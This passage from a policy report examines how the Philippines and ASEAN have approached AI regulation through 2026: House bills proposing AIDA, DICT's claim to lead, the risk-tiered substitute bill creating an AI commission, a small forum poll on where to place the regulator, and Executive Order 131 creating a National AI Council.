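For two years after the Guide, ASEAN mostly added more voluntary texts. In October 2024 the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly considered a resolution sponsored by the Philippines, *Encouragement in Strengthening Collaboration among ASEAN Member States on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A year later ASEAN (2025) declared that it was creating an AI safety network, which will share knowledge and coordinate research on a voluntary and non-binding basis, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional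 standards and risk management*. ASEAN's digital ministers made further AI commitments in January 2026, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence commitments in Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026). That month Modern Diplomacy's commentary *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) urged ASEAN to adopt binding rules while the Philippines held the chair.

On 11 February 2026, Faustino Dy III, Romualdez's successor as speaker, urged ASEAN's parliaments to pursue a law on responsible AI use, according to the Inquirer's *Asean must pursue law on responsible AI use* (2026). He spoke mainly about extremism and disinformation, at a course on terrorists' use of new technologies described in the ASEAN Inter-Parliamentary Assembly's *Training to Strengthen Capacities of Parliamentarians* (2026). Dy wanted the members' laws, oversight and standards to "move forward together", which suggests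 parallel national laws rather than the single regional framework Romualdez had promised. He cited a Philippine bill against fake news as a priority. Leaders at the 48th ASEAN Summit welcomed a Philippine proposal for a hub to help small businesses use AI, according to GMA News' *PH pushes AI hub proposal to support MSMEs* (2026).

The closest thing to a binding regional rule on AI is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ASEAN members signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as the bloc's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, in May 2027, and countries that are ready may start projects before the others. AI seems to be a small part of the agreement. Nuval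 (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, lists it under emerging technologies, as a means of promoting innovation. Neither journalist mentions duties for AI developers or compensation for people harmed by AI.

Some ASEAN members have gone further than the bloc. According to *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* (Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz, 2026), Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, places duties on developers and deployers based on the severity of a system's possible effects. Malaysia is drafting a bill and Thailand is refining draft principles for one, while Singapore still relies on model frameworks instead of a single statute. Bayongan, Huesca and Tupaz warn that people's protection now varies with the country they live in. These differences also weaken the cross-border case for guidelines, because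 a Philippine company that sells AI in Vietnam has to meet Vietnam's legal requirements whatever the ASEAN Guide recommends.

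## Who should regulate: Uy's department and the legislators

A binding AI law needs a body to enforce it, and DICT had no power to license or fine AI companies. While Uy was secretary, the House considered giving that job to a new agency outside his department. DICT officials agreed with the plan at a hearing in May 2024, but by February 2025 the department was claiming the lead on AI rules.

### The hearing of 6 May 2024

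The House Committee on Information and Communications Technology met that day to discuss the Barbers bill, HB 7396, which would create AIDA as a regulator. ABS-CBN reported that representatives of DICT and of the justice, education, agriculture and local government departments, among others, said they agreed with the bill's provisions. DICT would have had members on AIDA's board but would not have controlled its decisions, because the board would also have included outside experts and members from the science department, the privacy commission, the police and the national intelligence agency.

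DICT Undersecretary Batapa-Sigue said the country needed AI for efficiency, productivity and growth, and that the AI economy would grow by as much as $15 trillion by 2030. Another undersecretary, David Almirol Jr., asked for a bigger budget, saying the department had lost the division that was supposed to handle emerging technologies because there was no money for it.

ABS-CBN does not quote Uy, and he did not mention AIDA in the speeches and interviews described earlier. A secretary normally approves the department's position on a bill, so Uy probably accepted this one, but only DICT's agreement is on record.

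Monchito Ibrahim, lead convenor of the industry group Alliance of Tech Innovators for the Nation (ATIN), said it was too early to create a new agency. ATIN wanted Congress to empower DICT instead, since DICT was supposed to write the governance framework but had no regulatory power. Companies may have expected DICT to be the friendlier regulator, because its charter also makes it responsible for promoting their industry. They may also have preferred an existing department because it could start work sooner than an agency that had yet to hire anyone, though Almirol's account of the lost division weakens that argument.

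Dominic Ligot, the data analyst connected with the international safety report, wanted Congress to act fast because criminals were already using AI and the police were not equipped to respond. He took no position on which agency should regulate it. The science department asked legislators to align the AI bills with existing laws on privacy, cybercrime and consumer protection. The committee then agreed to form a technical working group to merge the bills. A week later the Revillas filed HB 10385. Its 2025 text puts an AI bureau inside DICT, which is close to what ATIN had asked for.

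### DICT's claim to lead

Ronda reported that in February 2025 Batapa-Sigue described DICT's plan to lead on AI rules and repeated Uy's caution. She also said the work would involve many sectors and disciplines but needed centralized leadership.

At the hearing, DICT agreed with the most ambitious AI bill then before the House. ATIN opposed a new agency but wanted to give DICT regulatory powers it had never had. Barbers told Filipinos to embrace AI because they could not avoid it, which is nearly what Uy had said in 2023. The dispute was therefore not simply between legislators who wanted more regulation and a department and industry that wanted less.

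A dispute over which body should regulate AI fits the evidence better, but not perfectly. If DICT had been protecting its own authority, it would presumably have objected to AIDA, which HB 7396 placed under the Office of the President. DICT may have agreed out of courtesy, since officials can endorse a bill's aims at a hearing and negotiate the details later. Or it may have meant to lead only until Congress created a regulator. Batapa-Sigue's reported remarks fit both explanations.

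The two questions are also hard to separate. HB 7396 left most of its rules to the regulator, so the choice of regulator would have largely decided how heavy the rules were. A department that also promotes the industry may regulate it more lightly, which gives anyone who shares Uy's fear of heavy rules some reason to prefer one and anyone who fears lenient rules a reason to avoid it. The difference is only limited, though, because AIDA would have had a similar double role.

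That same month, Ephraim Valenzuela of the Congressional Policy and Budget Research Department, a House think tank, urged the President to regulate AI by executive order until Congress passed a law, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov't to issue EO on AI regulation*. The order would create a government-wide AI council to coordinate the agencies, so no single department would be in charge of regulating AI.

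### The case for acting early

Senator Imee Marcos, the President's sister, made one of the first calls for regulation. In May 2023 she filed Senate Resolution 591, which asked for an inquiry into AI and the workers it might displace, according to a press release, the Senate of the Philippines' *IMEE* (2023). She worried about call centres and about factories that make parts for other companies. The resolution cited a prediction by Oxford Economics and Cisco that at least 1.1 million Philippine jobs would disappear by 2028. The release doesn't include the number of new jobs the study expected, so the figure can't be read as a net loss.

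Marcos wanted both chambers to draft measures against severe unemployment before businesses adopted AI widely. She also wanted them to amend the Intellectual Property Code, the Revised Penal Code and the Cybercrime Prevention Act, and asked companies to train workers for services that AI cannot easily replace. Uy shared her concern about jobs and her interest in retraining, but he feared that heavy rules would prevent adoption, while she wanted rules in place first.

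Her argument is strong for factories and offices that serve the domestic market, where a law can slow dismissals while workers retrain. It is weaker for outsourcing, the industry she worried about most, because the customers are abroad. If Congress bars a Manila call centre from replacing its agents with software, an American bank can still cancel its contract and buy the software itself, and the ban may lead it to do so sooner.

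Barbers gave a different reason in October 2024, when he renewed his call for AIDA. He said the science and education departments and the University of the Philippines had written or were writing their own AI policies, but "we still have no national agency yet" to regulate AI systematically. *Lawmaker seeks AI 'super regulator'* (Andrade, 2024) also reports his claim that almost all countries had begun drafting AI policies and laws. Barbers saw this foreign activity as a reason for the Philippines to hurry, while Uy, three months later, saw it as a reason to study what other countries were doing.

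| | Uy | Imee Marcos | Barbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Set no deadline for an AI law | Before businesses adopt AI widely | Soon, because other countries had started |
| Main risk | Losing the use of AI to heavy rules; also misuse, such as disinformation | Mass job losses | Being left behind, with no coordinated regulation |
| Instrument | Balanced legislation, policies on safety and ethics, one law on online harm | Senate inquiry, measures against unemployment, amendments to existing codes | HB 7396 |
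| Regulator | Named none; DICT agreed with AIDA in 2024 and claimed the lead in 2025 | Named none in her 2023 statement | AIDA |

Of the three, only Barbers made the choice of regulator central to his case. Uy and Marcos could have accepted AIDA, a stronger DICT, or amendments to existing laws with no new regulator.

### Rival homes for a regulator in 2025

After the 19th Congress ended and the bills lapsed, their successors proposed different regulators. *HB 00057* would create a bureau under DICT as the central authority over AI in government and business, according to Policy Observatory. Brian Poe's House bill kept the name AIDA but moved the agency to the Department of Science and Technology (DOST), according to *Brian Poe introduces innovative AI governance bill*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's tracker of pending bills lists Pia Cayetano's Senate proposal for a National AI Commission.

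*Bill that seeks to regulate use of artificial intelligence filed in Senate* quotes Cayetano's explanatory note on "an urgent need for a national framework" for safe, responsible and ethical AI. Uy had also asked for safety and ethics, but Cayetano wanted a statute and a dedicated commission to secure them, whereas Uy had spoken of "governance policies" without saying who should write or enforce them.

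By October 2025, some legislators were focusing less on jobs and more on deception. Migz Villafuerte, a House member from the Bicol region, said the 20th Congress had to write AI rules because of deepfakes that manipulate the public, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025). This shift brought their concerns closer to those of Uy, who had spent much of 2024 talking about deepfakes and online crime.

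In its *Position Paper on House Bills Promoting the Development and Regulation*, the Commission on Human Rights asked for a single "mother bill", an independent oversight body, and an assessment of the effects on human rights before anyone deploys AI. AIDA as Barbers designed it would have struggled to be independent, because its board would have included two agencies it was meant to oversee, the police and the national intelligence agency, both likely to use AI for surveillance. DICT has a less obvious conflict of interest, since it also runs government systems that a regulator might have to inspect.

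In mid-2025, a few months after DICT announced that it was taking charge, the President ordered another department, DOST, to lead research, compare foreign rules and make regular policy recommendations, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *Malacañang pushes for responsible AI use, warns vs disinformation ahead of SONA*. Uy had left the cabinet by then.

### The substitute bill of 2026

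The House eventually settled on a compromise. Its substitute bill, drafted by the working group under Javier Miguel Benitez, would create a Philippine AI Commission. According to *Shaping the Blueprint*, a University of the Philippines policy brief by Florano, Marfil and colleagues (2026), the commission would be attached to DICT for administration and budget but would operate autonomously. DICT, DOST and 15 other agencies would sit on an advisory council.

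Benitez presented the bill to business executives on 30 June 2026 as a way to regulate the risk without stifling innovation. Bayoran reports in *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation* that Benitez argued a credible legal framework would give companies more confidence. Benitez also said his team had compared international frameworks without copying any, which is roughly what Uy had advised. The bill's four risk levels (prohibited, high, limited and minimal) are nonetheless the ones commonly used to describe the European Union's AI Act.

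The risk levels address the main complaint about the Barbers bill, that every developer would have to register. According to Florano and colleagues, minimal-risk systems need no registration, limited-risk systems require only a light notification, and high-risk systems need full registration and an assessment that they meet the rules. The bill presumes that AI is high-risk in fields such as employment, finance, education, healthcare and elections. A student's small model would probably be exempt, and the imaginary dubbing company in Cebu would probably have to send a notice instead of waiting for a licence. A bank that scores borrowers with AI would face the full registration and assessment requirements.

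Some of the bill is still severe. Penalties run from 100,000 to 10 million pesos and from six months to twelve years in prison, though companies that can document compliance with recognized standards get some protection. One offence covers using AI to commit or conceal crimes "or Cause Harm", and carries at least six years in prison. Unless the full text defines harm narrowly, developers would struggle to know what the offence covers, and Uy's warning would apply to it. *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026) points out that more of the bill's provisions build AI than restrict it, for example by paying for researchers' access to computing power. But the number of provisions is a poor measure of the bill's burden, since one prison clause can deter more companies than several subsidies attract.

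The commission's initial funding would come from DICT's existing budget, which is awkward given Almirol's complaint in 2024. The bill also requires the regulator to meet set readiness standards before it can use its powers, The Manila Times reported. This protects companies from an agency that doesn't yet understand what it is regulating. But a commission that never gets enough staff might never qualify, which would leave nobody to enforce the law.

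Outside Congress, a small poll found opinion almost evenly split on where to put the regulator. Florano's team asked participants at a forum on 26 May 2026 which body it should be attached to. DICT received 39% of the answers, DOST 35% and the Office of the President 17%, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*. Only 23 people answered, so DICT led DOST by nine votes to eight. The brief's recommendations state that a plurality favoured DOST for both attachment and funding, but its results show this only for funding, where DOST had ten votes, a new budget line nine and DICT seven. Legislators would be unwise to give either result much weight, because the respondents were few and had chosen to attend the forum.

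Florano presented the brief to the working group on 13 July 2026, at a meeting with about 60 participants from government, business, universities and civil society. The text was still open to revision.

### Existing regulators and the European model

Ferrer (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, objects to the whole direction of the bills. Ferrer argues that Congress is borrowing from a European law written for places that build advanced AI, while the Philippines mostly uses AI built by others, and the harm comes through use. Ferrer's examples are the outsourcing industry, which had 1.57 million workers in 2023, and a deepfake video about the Vice President's impeachment that a senator shared and then defended.

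The criticism is right about where most of the harm arises, but it applies less to the substitute bill than it would to a law aimed at the builders of large models. The bill's high-risk list consists mainly of uses, such as hiring and lending, and the bill imposes duties on companies that deploy AI as well as on developers.

If the harm comes from how AI is used, though, the regulators that already supervise the users have much of the expertise. The central bank knows how lenders make decisions, and health regulators know how to test medical products. A central AI body that bypassed them would have to learn all this itself, and companies might get conflicting orders. The substitute bill requires the commission to consult sector regulators when it writes its rules. That helps, but it doesn't settle who investigates when a bank's software wrongly rejects a borrower. The central bank, the privacy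 commission and the AI commission could each claim the case or leave it to the others.

A central body has advantages where no sector regulator exists, as with hiring software or general-purpose chatbots. It can also employ scarce specialists whom all the regulators share. A sensible division would have the commission set technical standards and run tests, and leave enforcement in banking and medicine to existing regulators. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* describes the country's efforts as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates, so Congress would have to write that division into the law.

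### Congress, DICT and the executive order of November 2026

Congress moved faster on online deception than on AI in general. By early June 2026, the House had passed a bill against troll farms and fake accounts that also covers undisclosed AI-generated media meant to mislead the public, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). The bill resembles part of the broader law on online harm that Uy had wanted.

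DICT's lack of power became a political problem that September, when the House held up the department's budget over its response to online harms. Deputy Speaker Janette Garin said lawmakers believed DICT lacked "the authority or resolve" to confront large platforms, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House holds DICT budget over weak response to online harms* (2026). These problems have different remedies. If DICT lacked authority, as Ibrahim had told the House more than two years earlier, Congress itself had to supply it. A department that cannot act against platforms would also struggle to build the trust that Henry Aguda, its secretary in May 2026, thought AI adoption needed.

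The planning department, not DICT, produced the executive branch's own framework. In April 2026 an undersecretary at the department expected to finish it within two months, according to *Philippine AI governance framework set for rollout*. In September the planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, told reporters that it was "already done, more or less" and that the President had asked for changes to make it more flexible. *AI governance framework coming* describes it as the government's formal AI policy, with DICT and DOST continuing to run AI programmes in fields such as education, health and agriculture.

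President Marcos adopted the framework on 12 November 2026 through Executive Order 131, which also created a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to him. The executive secretary, the President's chief administrative aide, chairs the council, and the planning secretary is vice chair, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). DICT holds neither post. The framework covers ethics, standards and assurance, policy tools matched to risk, and resources. Claire Castro, the palace press officer, said the President wanted a single direction for AI in the country, according to Docot's *Castro* (2026).

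Valenzuela had proposed a similar arrangement 21 months earlier, with an executive order and a coordinating council to fill the gap until Congress acts. The council coordinates and supervises the government's AI work, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026). But an executive order cannot create new crimes, and a later president can revoke it.

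Congress does not appear to have passed a general AI law by early December 2026. The July version of the substitute bill would create an AI council chaired from the President's office and an AI commission attached to DICT. If Congress passes that version, legislators will need to decide which body has final authority over the rules.
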